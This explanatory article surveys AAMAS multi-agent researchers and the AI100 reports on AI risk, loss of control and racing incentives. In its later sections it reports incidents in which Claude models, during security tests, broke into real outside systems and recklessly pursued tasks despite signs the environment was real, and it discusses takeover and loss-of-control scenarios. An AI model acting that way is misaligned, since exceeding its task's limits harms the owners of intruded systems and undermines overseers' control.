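# Leading researchers of the AAMAS multi-agent systems community and their views on AI risk

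## The AAMAS community and its leading researchers

The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) is the main academic meeting for people who study computer systems that act on their own and interact with one another. It has taken place every year since 2002, and the nonprofit International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) runs it. Several of the field's best-known researchers have spoken publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and they disagree about which deserve attention first.

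In this field, an agent is a computer system that acts on its own toward goals in some environment. Hadi Hosseini, the foundation's president, also applies the word to people and organizations in Penn State's *IST researcher elected president of global intelligent systems foundation*. Hosseini's usual example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which senses the room and chooses whether to turn or go forward to clean the floor. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes including people, that cooperate, compete or negotiate.

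Suppose a grocer and a haulage firm each use a software agent to agree on a delivery time. The grocer's agent is instructed to get the goods as close to 7 a.m. as possible and to accept nothing after 10. For the haulier, delivery is cheapest at 11 and impossible before 9. Any time between 9 and 10 would suit both, but neither agent can see the other's limit, so they trade offers (7, then 11, then 8, then 10:30) until one proposes a time that the other's instructions allow. Even a system this small raises hard questions. An agent that concedes slowly may get a better time, or no delivery at all. An agent that misstates its limit may do better still, so whoever designs the bargaining rules has reason to look for ones that remove the advantage of misstating it. The grocer also has to trust the agent to act on preferences that nobody wrote down.

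### The conference and the foundation

Research on multi-agent systems is much older than the AAMAS conference. Jaime Sichman traces the interest in distributed problem solving by groups of agents to the late 1970s. He is one of five veterans whose reflections Endriss, Nowé and colleagues (2021) collected in *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* for the conference's twentieth edition. At first, researchers worked in separate circles. North American, Japanese and European communities jointly organized the first International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (ICMAS) in 1995, as Lesser and Gasser (1995) record in *1st International Conference on Multiagent Systems*. The Autonomous Agents conference, which began in 1997, focused more on building complete agents, including robots. A smaller workshop, ATAL, covered agent theories, architectures and languages.

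The three events merged in Bologna in July 2002. AAMAS's *Past Events* counts that meeting as the sixth Autonomous Agents conference, the fifth ICMAS and the ninth ATAL. Maria Gini, who took part in the decision, recalls that the aim was to keep the field from splitting into too many small conferences. The organizers of the first AAMAS also hoped for more exchange between theory and experiment, and between designers of single agents and designers of whole agent societies. The first meeting drew 546 submissions. Over 1,000 people registered for the 2021 meeting, which was held online. That year Victor Lesser, another veteran of the field, doubted that researchers in one area of AAMAS knew the open questions in another, and thought the field could still split up.

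IFAAMAS does most of its work through committees, which oversee the choice of conference sites and chairs, select research award winners, support summer schools and run elections. Its board has 27 members, who serve six-year terms, and the community replaces a third of them every two years, most recently in 2026. Hosseini, an associate professor at Penn State, succeeded Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University in St. Louis as president on May 29, 2026.

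The *Charter for the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* lists eight aims for IFAAMAS, two of which relate to public debate. The foundation is to act as an "authoritative and responsible international voice" for the community and to raise awareness among members of the professional, legal and ethical issues in their work. The charter does not mention safety or catastrophic risk, so any opinion on either from a former president or director is that person's own.

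### Seven researchers

The field's main career honor is the Autonomous Agents Research Award, which the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGAI) has given every year since 2001. IFAAMAS's *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award* lists Katia Sycara (2002), Nick Jennings (2003), Michael Wooldridge (2006), Sarit Kraus (2007), Peter Stone (2016) and Edith Elkind (2023) among the winners. Michael Luck has not won the award, but he and these six winners have all served on the IFAAMAS board.

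Wooldridge is the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Oxford. The award citation in ACM SIGAI's *The ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award* credits him with foundational work on the logic of multi-agent systems, especially formal theories of how agents cooperate and communicate. According to his own page, *Michael Wooldridge*, he was general chair of AAMAS in 2003, program chair in 2005, and president of IFAAMAS from 2007 to 2009, and he co-edited the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* for six years. The Royal Society made him a Fellow in 2026, according to Academia Europaea's *Michael Wooldridge*. He doubts that existential risk should be the top concern about AI.

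Wooldridge and Jennings wrote "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice" (1995), which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, University of Oxford* describes as the field's defining publication. Jennings has been Vice-Chancellor of Loughborough University since October 2021 and was earlier the British government's first Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security. According to Loughborough University's *Professor Nick Jennings*, his research covers automated negotiation, coordination between agents, and models of trust and reputation. He was the founding editor of the journal and a founding director of IFAAMAS, which gave two of his papers its influential paper award, in 2018 and 2024. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, he and the charity Rescue Global deployed a system that identified villages the charity's standard approach had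 missed and that needed water filters.

Kraus is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where she heads research in artificial intelligence. She pioneered computational negotiation and automated coalition formation, in which agents decide whom to team up with and for which task. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she was general co-chair of AAMAS 2005 and received influential paper awards from IFAAMAS in 2007 and 2014.

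Sycara holds the Edward Fredkin research chair at Carnegie Mellon University, and the university's *Networked Robots* also lists her as Associate Director of Faculty. The ACM SIGAI award citation names her work on agent architectures, negotiation and "middle agents", which connect agents that need a service with agents that offer one. It also credits her with a major role in organizing the journal and the Autonomous Agents conferences. She gave her award lecture at the first AAMAS. Her current interests include teams of people and robots.

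Luck is Deputy Vice-Chancellor and Provost at Sussex. Before moving there in September 2023, he was founding director of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at King's College London and director of a doctoral training center in safe and trusted AI, according to the University of Sussex's *Professor Michael Luck*. His best-known contributions are a formal account of agency and autonomy, first published with Mark d'Inverno in 1995, and two roadmaps for agent research that he and colleagues wrote for AgentLink, a European network. He was general co-chair of AAMAS 2010, according to King's College London's *Professor Michael Luck*, and was editor-in-chief of the journal in 2021.

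Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, works on agents that learn, and has applied this work to robot soccer, traffic management and automated trading. ACM SIGAI singled out his formulation of "ad hoc teamwork", the problem of how an agent can cooperate with teammates when they have had no chance to agree on a plan. Outside the field he is better known for chairing the 2016 panel of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of artificial intelligence.

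Elkind was a professor at Oxford when she won the 2023 award. She works on computational social choice, the study of how agents with different preferences can reach a joint decision by voting or similar rules, and how hard those rules are to compute or manipulate. She has been program chair and general chair of AAMAS.

The statements of these seven people can't show how common a view is among AAMAS researchers, which would take a survey of the members. The charter counts as a member everyone who might submit papers to the conference and attend it, well over a thousand people based on the 2021 figures. Even among the 27 winners of the research award, these six are a minority. They are also senior, and two of them now run or help run universities. Researchers who speak to the press and to parliaments may well hold firmer opinions than colleagues who do not.

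### Why the field bears on AI risk

Companies now deploy agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to book meetings, coordinate supply chains and assist with research. Once many such agents act for different owners, the delivery problem returns on a larger scale. AAMAS researchers had worked on its parts for decades. A 1985 paper by Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University is among those IFAAMAS has honored as influential. In 2001, Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi published a theory of how much freedom a person should leave to an agent acting for them. A 2005 AgentLink roadmap that Luck co-wrote named trust and reputation among six main areas for research. Others studied norms, which are rules of conduct for agents with sanctions for breaking them. Luck argues in Endriss and colleagues that this work could now help regulate AI.

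For her doctorate, which she finished in 1989, Kraus wrote a program called Diplomat to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and are free to betray them. By her own recollection, it won all three games it played against people, it broke agreements when necessary, and the people who negotiated with it could not tell that it was a computer. Three games are too few to measure its skill, but at least one researcher in this field had seen a machine break promises strategically more than thirty years before Meta's Cicero, a far larger system, played the same game.

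It is less clear how much this work can do for safety. Gini concedes that research on agent architectures has not led to many systems in real use. Luck answers this common complaint by saying that agents are in use under other names, for example in trading systems whose owners preferred to say little about them. More fundamentally, Lesser writes that the field still lacks comprehensive theories that explain and predict how a distributed system will perform, and that it has made only limited progress toward them in forty years. If Lesser is right, AAMAS researchers are much better placed to identify what might go wrong when many agents interact than to predict what will.

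The effective goals of a language model are harder to determine than those of agents in much of the classical work, where a designer states each agent's goals outright, as the grocer did. A language model takes instructions in ordinary prose and gets its dispositions from training. Hosseini told Penn State that advanced models make the old interaction problems "even more complex and urgent". As president of IFAAMAS, Hosseini has an obvious interest in the field's relevance, but the point does not depend on that, because a theorem about agents with known preferences applies to a language model only to the extent that someone can establish its preferences.

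Doing this technical work does not imply an opinion about AI risk. A researcher who spends a career on trust between machines may dismiss the risk of human extinction, or may take it seriously without ever publishing on it.

"Risk" here covers several things, including existential risk and loss of control. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The first term describes how bad an outcome is and the second describes how it comes about, so an existential catastrophe and a loss of control can each occur without the other. If a grocer cancels an order and the AI agent handling it keeps buying until the account is empty, the grocer has lost control of the agent, but the damage is limited to one shop's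 savings. People could also cause an existential catastrophe without losing control, by using an obedient AI system to design a lethal pathogen.

That second case is misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm. A rival who has an agent fill the haulier's timetable with false bookings is also misusing AI. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, the grocer's agent accepts 9:30 on a day when the shop is shut because the instructions left out the holiday. Social harms, such as lost jobs or unfair treatment of some group, can build up from the ordinary use of systems that work as designed. These categories overlap, and an accident or a misuse could in principle grow into a catastrophe. But a person can worry a lot about one and hardly at all about another without contradiction, and most disagreements among the seven come from such differences.

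Gini's contribution to the 2021 collection shows how easily the categories are confused. She begins with the public fear that AI has gone too far and that "we lost control of it", then turns to a different problem, AI systems that make wrong decisions because they lack knowledge. These are accidents in the sense above. She traces the underlying weakness, that AI systems do not recognize the limits of their knowledge, back to early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. She considers making people the final decision makers as one remedy. But people are poor at attending to many things at once, and a supervisor watching forty agents may be able to stop any of them but not notice in time which one to stop. Gini wrote that it was still an open problem how to give agents enough autonomy to be useful while people keep enough supervision.

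## Michael Wooldridge's case against putting existential risk first

Michael Wooldridge has spent years arguing in books, lectures, interviews and evidence to Parliament that the public fear that people have lost control of AI is misplaced. But he expects people to die because companies release badly safeguarded products, and he thinks talk of human extinction leaves too little room to discuss such harms. He also chaired the 2026 AI100 report, but that is a committee's work, and the views below are his own.

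### Why he rejects the singularity

One chapter of his popular history *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) is titled "The Singularity Is Bullshit". The singularity is the point at which machines match human intelligence and start making themselves smarter, until humans lose control of the process. In an interview with Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, he called this story "deeply implausible" and noted that it is the plot of many science fiction films.

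The story requires machines to reach human-level intelligence, to be able to improve their own design, and to make these gains faster than people can respond. Wooldridge questioned whether machines were anywhere near human level when he appeared before the House of Lords committee on AI in October 2017. Beside him was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and whose work had helped make existential risk from AI a subject of study. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, Wooldridge said that all the real progress of the previous decade had been in narrow AI, which learns one task, such as recognizing faces, from a great many examples. He said general AI, which he described as the dream of conscious machines, was "not in sight", but added that this did not make it impossible. Three years later, in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected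 oral evidence* (2020), he stood by his predictions. He has since said that "we know of no path" from present technology to the singularity.

This claim is about what researchers know, and their record of foreseeing advances is not good. In an interview with Evans (2023), *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, Wooldridge compared large language models to "weird things beamed down to Earth" and said they had suddenly made possible what had been only philosophical debate until three years before. If the field's leading figures did not foresee those systems, their failure to see a path to the next step is weak evidence that the path is long.

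His definition of general AI also combines two traits that need not occur together. He told the Lords that it meant self-aware machines that can hold a conversation like the one in the committee room. Machines can now hold the conversation, but nobody has shown that they are self-aware. The argument for existential risk requires only that a system be very capable and act against people's intentions, not that it be self-aware.

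The same gap appears in Wooldridge's reasons for thinking a takeover improbable. He told Evans that nobody need worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over", and that anyone who looks at how it works will see that there is no mind on the other side of the screen, only a very impressive statistical algorithm. That is a good answer to someone who fears that the machine will come to resent us, but a poor one to someone who fears an agent with badly written instructions. Such an agent can do harm without a mind, as the grocer's agent does when it keeps buying until the account is empty.

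He also said that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario for how AI might be an existential risk. This is the most serious part of his case. One reply uses an example from his own evidence to the Lords, the program AlphaGo, which plays world-class Go but cannot explain how. An amateur playing AlphaGo can be sure of losing without being able to name a move that will cause the loss, so the lack of a detailed scenario is not much comfort against a more capable opponent. Wooldridge could answer that AlphaGo's superiority at Go is on record, whereas nobody has shown a system with comparable superiority at gaining power over people, so the reply works only for someone who already expects such systems to arrive.

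When Bi asked why the story has so many followers, Wooldridge pointed to *Frankenstein* and to parents' fear that their child will turn on them. This may well explain the story's appeal, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true, as Bi granted when he compared people who worry about existential risk to Christians who expected the end of the world.

### The distraction argument

Wooldridge's other complaint is that existential risk takes attention away from other problems. He told Bi, borrowing a colleague's phrase, that it tends to "suck all the oxygen out of the room". He warned Evans that nothing else might ever get discussed, even though AI was already causing harms that needed regulation.

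The distraction argument is that politicians, journalists and researchers should spend less time on existential risk. It depends on four claims, all of which must be true: their time is limited, existential risk takes up a large part of it, they would otherwise spend that part on present harms, and present harms deserve it more.

The shortage of time is real. Near the end of the 2017 hearing, the chairman had about two minutes left for two questions. But the committee asked about jobs, health data, ethics, schools and Britain's standing against Canada and China, and never about extinction, even though Bostrom was there. The follow-up hearing in 2020 did not touch on extinction either. Both hearings took place before ChatGPT, and Wooldridge says the problem was worst in the excitement after its release, when he thought the debate became "slightly hysterical". By 2025 he told Bi that the debate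 had calmed down, so by his own account the crowding out was at its worst for a fairly short time.

It is harder to know what people would have talked about instead. Bi said in the interview that existential risk had the dominant share of funding and talent, but gave no figures, and Wooldridge neither confirmed nor disputed the claim. Even a large share would not prove that present harms lost out, since alarm about extinction may bring in politicians who would otherwise have ignored AI. Wooldridge's remarks to Evans suggest something of the kind. He worried in that interview that nothing but existential risk would be discussed, but he also praised the British government for being "very active" on AI risks, and the scenario he cited from its work was about ordinary misuse.

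His best reply is that a count of topics would not show the damage. A minister who has made a speech about extinction may feel that AI has been dealt with, and a company may be more comfortable discussing a distant catastrophe than a rule about the product it sells today. But many proposed measures would help with both present harms and existential risk. Testing before release, incident reporting and a power to withdraw products would protect a teenager who asks a chatbot for medical advice and also restrain an agent that oversteps its instructions. When one measure covers both dangers, attention to one does not distract from the other. The two still compete for money and staff that can go to only one of them, as with research on controlling machines far more intelligent than people.

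Whether present harms deserve more of that money depends on how probable the catastrophe is. Wooldridge fairly described to Bi the opposing argument, which multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, the expected loss among the eight billion people alive is 800,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of attention. At one in ten billion, the expected loss is less than one life. The calculation is therefore only useful if there are reasons for the probability chosen, so the distraction argument depends on Wooldridge's claim that nobody has described a plausible route to disaster.

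Wooldridge objects to how much of the debate about AI is devoted to existential risk, but he does not think the subject should be off limits. The Royal Institution's *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* lists whether AI might be a risk to humanity among the questions for his 2023 televised lectures.

### What he fears instead

The dangers Wooldridge stresses come from people who misuse AI or trust it too much. In 2017 he asked the Lords to imagine a £20 toy drone carrying explosive, a camera and a tiny computer. The software would only need to recognize a human being, without identifying the person, and make the drone fly down and explode. He said a smart master's student could already build it, and suggested that countries cooperate against such weapons as they had against landmines.

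In 2020 Wooldridge named the abuse of personal data as the greatest risk, followed by complacency. His example of complacency was a system in Durham for judging whether the police should hold people in custody overnight. He said people start to rely on such a system because it seems to make the right decisions, even though the technology is "really brittle". He wanted people to treat AI as one more opinion and make the judgment themselves.

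By 2023 Wooldridge was worried about AI managing workers. According to Fox News, he told the Guardian about systems that would monitor employees' emails, give them constant feedback and perhaps decide whom to fire, and said early examples were already available. He told Evans about a teenager too embarrassed to see a doctor, who asks a chatbot about symptoms and gets bad advice. Responsible companies try to block such questions, but users can get around the blocks, and other companies won't bother to add them. He also expected misinformation to be a serious problem in the upcoming British, American and Indian elections.

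His views on regulation also seem to have changed. In 2017 he opposed a general AI law and preferred to look at particular areas such as health care and data protection. In 2023 he still wanted to support innovation but feared that models without safeguards would spread until they became "impossible to govern".

In 2026 Wooldridge also predicted that companies' rush to bring AI products to market would lead to a disaster, which he thinks could permanently damage public trust in AI. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives two examples of what he has in mind: a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. In 2017 he had told the Lords that the technology for driverless cars was "solved" and that what remained was mostly to roll it out, which is the stage his later warning concerns.

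### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why a careful company doesn't slow down, even if haste is dangerous. It is one of Wooldridge's fields and the subject of his latest popular book, *Life Lessons from Game Theory* (2026).

Suppose two firms are about to release competing AI products. Each can restrain itself and finish its safety tests, or race and skip some of them. The table shows invented payoffs for each outcome, with firm A's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

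| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not help, because A gains 1 by racing however sure it is that B will restrain.

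If a regulator imposes a fine of more than 1 on every firm that races, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. But if inspectors detect only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 2 to have the same effect.

Verification without a penalty changes nothing if the firms choose only once, since A would race even if it could see exactly what B was doing. Verification matters when they choose repeatedly. Suppose they agree to show restraint every year, and each will race forever once it finds the other cheating. A firm that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile for any firm that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If cheating can go unnoticed for two years, that threshold rises to about 71 percent, so slow inspections make the agreement harder to sustain.

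People disagree about whether the real race has this structure. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a nuclear arms race might be a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the AI race is one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that both countries would grow most if they cooperated, but that their actual incentives lead them to sabotage each other. Roussel and colleagues (2026), whose work the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven presents in *The Selfish Moratorium*, found that racing toward superintelligence is not always a country's best strategy and that under some conditions a moratorium is in its own interest.

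Much depends on which firms a disaster would harm. The disaster Wooldridge describes would damage trust in the whole industry, including careful firms. Suppose the risk of such a disaster lowers each firm's payoff by 1.5 whenever at least one firm races. A firm that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival races, a firm loses 0.5 by holding back and gains 0.5 by racing. Each firm therefore wants to do whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Trust between the firms does help here, because a firm will hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

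The pseudonymous act65 makes the same point about loss of control in *Why AGI is not like climate change*. A company that expects to lose control of what it builds has much less to gain from building it first. This is awkward for Wooldridge, who has been telling the public that the danger is remote, because the race would be easier to stop if companies believed that loss of control was a real danger to themselves. He can reply that an ordinary disaster gives them the same reason to hold back if they expect it to be bad enough. Their haste suggests that they don't expect a disaster that bad, or that each expects somebody else to bear the harm.

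### The limits of current AI

Wooldridge won the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize for science communication and gave the prize lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised", on February 18, 2026. People had expected AI to be remorselessly logical, but according to the abstract on the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), systems such as ChatGPT cannot tell what is true, are "hopelessly inconsistent" and have no sense of the limits of their own knowledge. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he did not intend the talk as a critique of AI. He contrasted language models, which match patterns in vast amounts of data, with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer solves a well-defined problem precisely and reliably. A route planner that computes the shortest road between two towns is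 a simple example of algorithmic intelligence.

Nine months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The result is as precise and reliable as mathematics can offer, and a language model did much of the work. Evidently, a model that cannot always tell truth from falsehood can still achieve a great deal when a separate program checks its output. Wooldridge had partly anticipated this in 2023, when he suggested to Evans that one model might write a text and another criticize it until they agreed on the facts.

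His charge of inconsistency has held up better, though "hopelessly" is now too strong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The test used only questions that some model had already got wrong, so models should do better in everyday use. Still, a company that tests its product once per question would miss most of these failures, and Wooldridge warned the Lords about this kind of complacency in 2020.

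### Haste and loss of control

These results make it harder to argue that AI is too limited to be dangerous on a large scale. They also raise the question of whether Wooldridge's fear of haste gives him a reason to worry about loss of control. On the day of Wooldridge's lecture, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the race between companies could end in human extinction. Some researchers in Wooldridge's field also give extreme risks more weight than he does.

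Wooldridge and Russell worry about the same haste but disagree about how bad its results could be. A company that skips the tests that would catch a lethal update for a car will probably also skip tests of whether an agent stays within its instructions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes failures of the second kind. In four incidents during security tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

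People made the original mistake, and the models went ahead when they had reason to stop. None of this required a mind or a wish to escape, and it was not loss of control in the full sense. But it undercuts the reassurance Wooldridge gave in 2023, because a language model can break into somebody else's computer while carrying out a task, even if examining how it works shows that it has no intentions of its own.

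So his fear of the race supports the worry about loss of control, at least as a kind of accident that haste makes more likely. It does not by itself support the fear of extinction, because an accident would also have to spread beyond anyone's power to contain it, and a company's carelessness does not show that it would. Wooldridge can consistently expect people to lose control of agents and still doubt that agents will end humanity. But he then needs a reason to think the damage will stay limited. The weakness of current systems is one such reason, but it may not last.

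## Peter Stone and the AI100 reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

In 2016, a panel chaired by Peter Stone wrote for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. In November 2026, another AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge, wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were now emerging. The three AI100 reports show how expert panels changed their treatment of superhuman AI and loss of control over a decade, but they are weaker evidence of what Stone and Wooldridge themselves think.

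### How AI100 works

AI100 grew out of a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. According to AI100, the panel's questions were too large for one study, so the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a 100-year program, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

A standing committee of experts in computer science, ethics, economics and other fields runs the project. Every five years it frames the questions and recruits a study panel, which writes the report. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) administers AI100. The institute's *New report assesses progress and risks artificial intelligence* describes 14 questions for the second report, and its seminar page, *AI100* (2026), describes 12 standing questions and two "deep dives" for the third. The standing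 questions stay the same so that readers can compare each panel's answers with the last panel's.

| Report | Panel chair | Panel size | Committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) | Peter Stone | 17 | Barbara Grosz |
| *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) | Michael Littman | 17 | Peter Stone |
| *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) | Michael Wooldridge | 12 | Sheila McIlraith |

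Stone led the writing of the 2016 report, and Sarit Kraus was on its panel. For the 2021 report, Stone chaired the committee that set the questions and chose the writers.

The choice of questions strongly affects which risks a panel studies. In his founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), Horvitz listed loss of control among the topics to study. He asked whether superintelligent systems might one day act against human wishes, how that could happen, and what research would make it less likely. The first panel had the narrower task of assessing AI's effects on a typical North American city by 2030. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel examined eight areas of life in which AI was already starting to affect cities. Experts asked to write about transport, clinics and classrooms over the next 14 years have little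 reason to study human extinction.

### Stone's "conscious decision"

Stone's panel did address the subject, though, writing that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". It also found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, reasoning that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to soon.

When John Markoff of the New York Times asked about the singularity for *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Stone said it had been a "conscious decision" not to give the idea credence in the report. That goes further than calling it out of scope, because denying an idea credence means judging it. A panel on city life can leave out extinction without implying anything about how likely it is.

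Grosz and Stone give one reason for the judgment in their 2018 column, where they write that the report concentrated on specialized AI because general intelligence was much further from being realized. Another reason was public misunderstanding. When the report came out, Stone said that most of what people knew about AI came from science fiction, and that the study offered a realistic basis for discussion. Such misunderstanding may well lead legislators to write bad laws. Stone told Markoff that the panel was not against regulation but thought there was a right way and a wrong way to do it.

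These reasons support some of the panel's claims better than others. The claim that AI was not an imminent threat has held up, since ten years have passed without a catastrophe. The distance of general AI was a fair reason to leave it out of a report about 2030. But the claim that superhuman machines are probably impossible needs evidence that machine intelligence has a limit at or near the human level, and slow progress doesn't show that. Six months before the report appeared, AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo was a specialized program, but the panel would still have to explain why machines could not reach that level at many tasks when one had reached it at Go.

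The test of self-sustaining long-term goals is also too narrow, because the grocer's runaway agent had no such goals. If the same fault occurred in software that ran a power grid, people could lose control of the grid even with no superhuman robot involved.

### Control returns in the 2021 report

Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the second panel. One of its standing questions was what the most pressing dangers of AI are. According to a World Economic Forum article (2021), the report argued that worries about superintelligent machines were premature because such machines would require AI far more capable than any then available. In that account, the main concern was incompetent machines with less than human intelligence.

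The panel's leading example of a danger was "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating AI as a cure for problems when it is only a tool. For example, a city that buys software to decide which families need a social worker's visit may stop asking why so many families are in trouble. The panel also discussed statistical predictions in criminal justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine.

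But in the same section, the panel warned that the consequences of losing "meaningful control" over AI systems became more concerning as the systems grew more capable and more deeply built into society's infrastructure. It pointed to research on making systems less dependent on explicit objectives, which designers easily get wrong. The grocer's instructions, which left out the holiday, were such an objective. The same omission could do more harm in a more capable system, because the system would find more ways to satisfy the instructions as written.

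So the 2021 panel had already moved some way from the 2016 one. It treated loss of control as a problem that grows with capability and use, which does not depend on predicting a superhuman machine. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) reported that the panel also stressed that humans and machines have different forms of intelligence. If that is right, there may be no single point at which AI becomes "superhuman". A system could be far better than people at finding flaws in software and far worse at recognizing when it should leave those flaws alone, and so fit neither side of the contrast between incompetent and superintelligent machines.

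The argument that worry is premature also depends on predicting how soon more capable machines will arrive, which the 2021 panel did not do well. Iyad Rahwan, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, served on the 2026 panel. In an interview published in German, hpd's *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026), he said that the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had failed to predict the "ChatGPT moment". OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the report came out.

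Rahwan put the error down partly to scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers had assumed that smarter machines would need new scientific ideas, which take an unpredictable time to arrive. But they could make a lot of progress by enlarging the models they already had, which a company can do as fast as it can buy chips. This doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too cautious, or that researchers are wrong about whether capable systems will obey. Still, the error does make it risky to postpone safety research until the machines that need it seem close.

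### Which science fiction?

Wooldridge's panel of 12 included Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker, and Toby Walsh, who had also been on the 2021 panel. The tenth of the panel's 12 main takeaways is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that older ethical concerns need more attention too. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces all 12 in full.

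The sentence does not identify the risks or their probability, but other takeaways include possible examples. The 2026 panel wrote that military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". Stone's 2016 panel had left out warfare because it considered the subject beyond its scope and expertise, according to Markoff. The 2026 panel also wrote that AI-made images, sound and video had ended the assumption that recordings are trustworthy evidence. Both developments would have looked like science fiction a generation ago, but the danger in each comes mainly from people using AI as they intend.

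The takeaway on cybersecurity comes closer to loss of control, because it separates people's abuse of AI from the possibility that powerful AI systems themselves "might cause real-world harms". The panel had some evidence of the capability involved. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel found AI systems had discovered serious security flaws in code. This skill can help a bank's engineers repair flaws, but it also lets an attacker, or an agent that ignores the limits of its task, get into the bank. Anthropic's four incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, fit the possibility of harm by AI systems themselves well. The panel's "might" is reasonable, since the incidents show that such harm can happen but not that it would spread beyond human control.

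The change since 2016 is therefore smaller than the phrase about science fiction suggests. Both panels could have been right about their own time, since a risk absent in one decade can emerge in the next. They disagree about superhuman machines only if the 2026 panel meant to include those among the risks, which is unclear from the takeaway.

The panel wrote that scaling was running into shortages of data and computing power. Constantin reports that it still expected gains from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer, so the shortages may not delay more dangerous systems. The panel added that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, and it warned that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it". It listed mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming, and the proof of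 the Riemann hypothesis came out later the same month.

The panel was also concerned that the public had had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, and that there was little international agreement on how to govern it. "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'", a Financial Times article listed by Stanford HAI, reports the panel's argument that society should treat deployment as a collective choice, not an inevitability. Deployment choices could lead to a loss of control that the films do not show. If a hospital hands its staffing, then its admissions, then its budget to software, and lets go the people who did those jobs, it may be unable to take the work back even though the software never disobeyed anyone.

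### The AAAI panel and its survey

Between the second and third AI100 studies, Stone and Wooldridge worked together on the report of the AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which was led by the society's president, Francesca Rossi, and covered 17 topics. The panel wrote that ethical and safety risks had become more urgent and that the technical and regulatory means to deal with them were lacking. It singled out AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons. It also wrote that language models let agents make more flexible decisions but add cost and complexity, and it wanted to combine them with the AAMAS community's older research on cooperation and negotiation.

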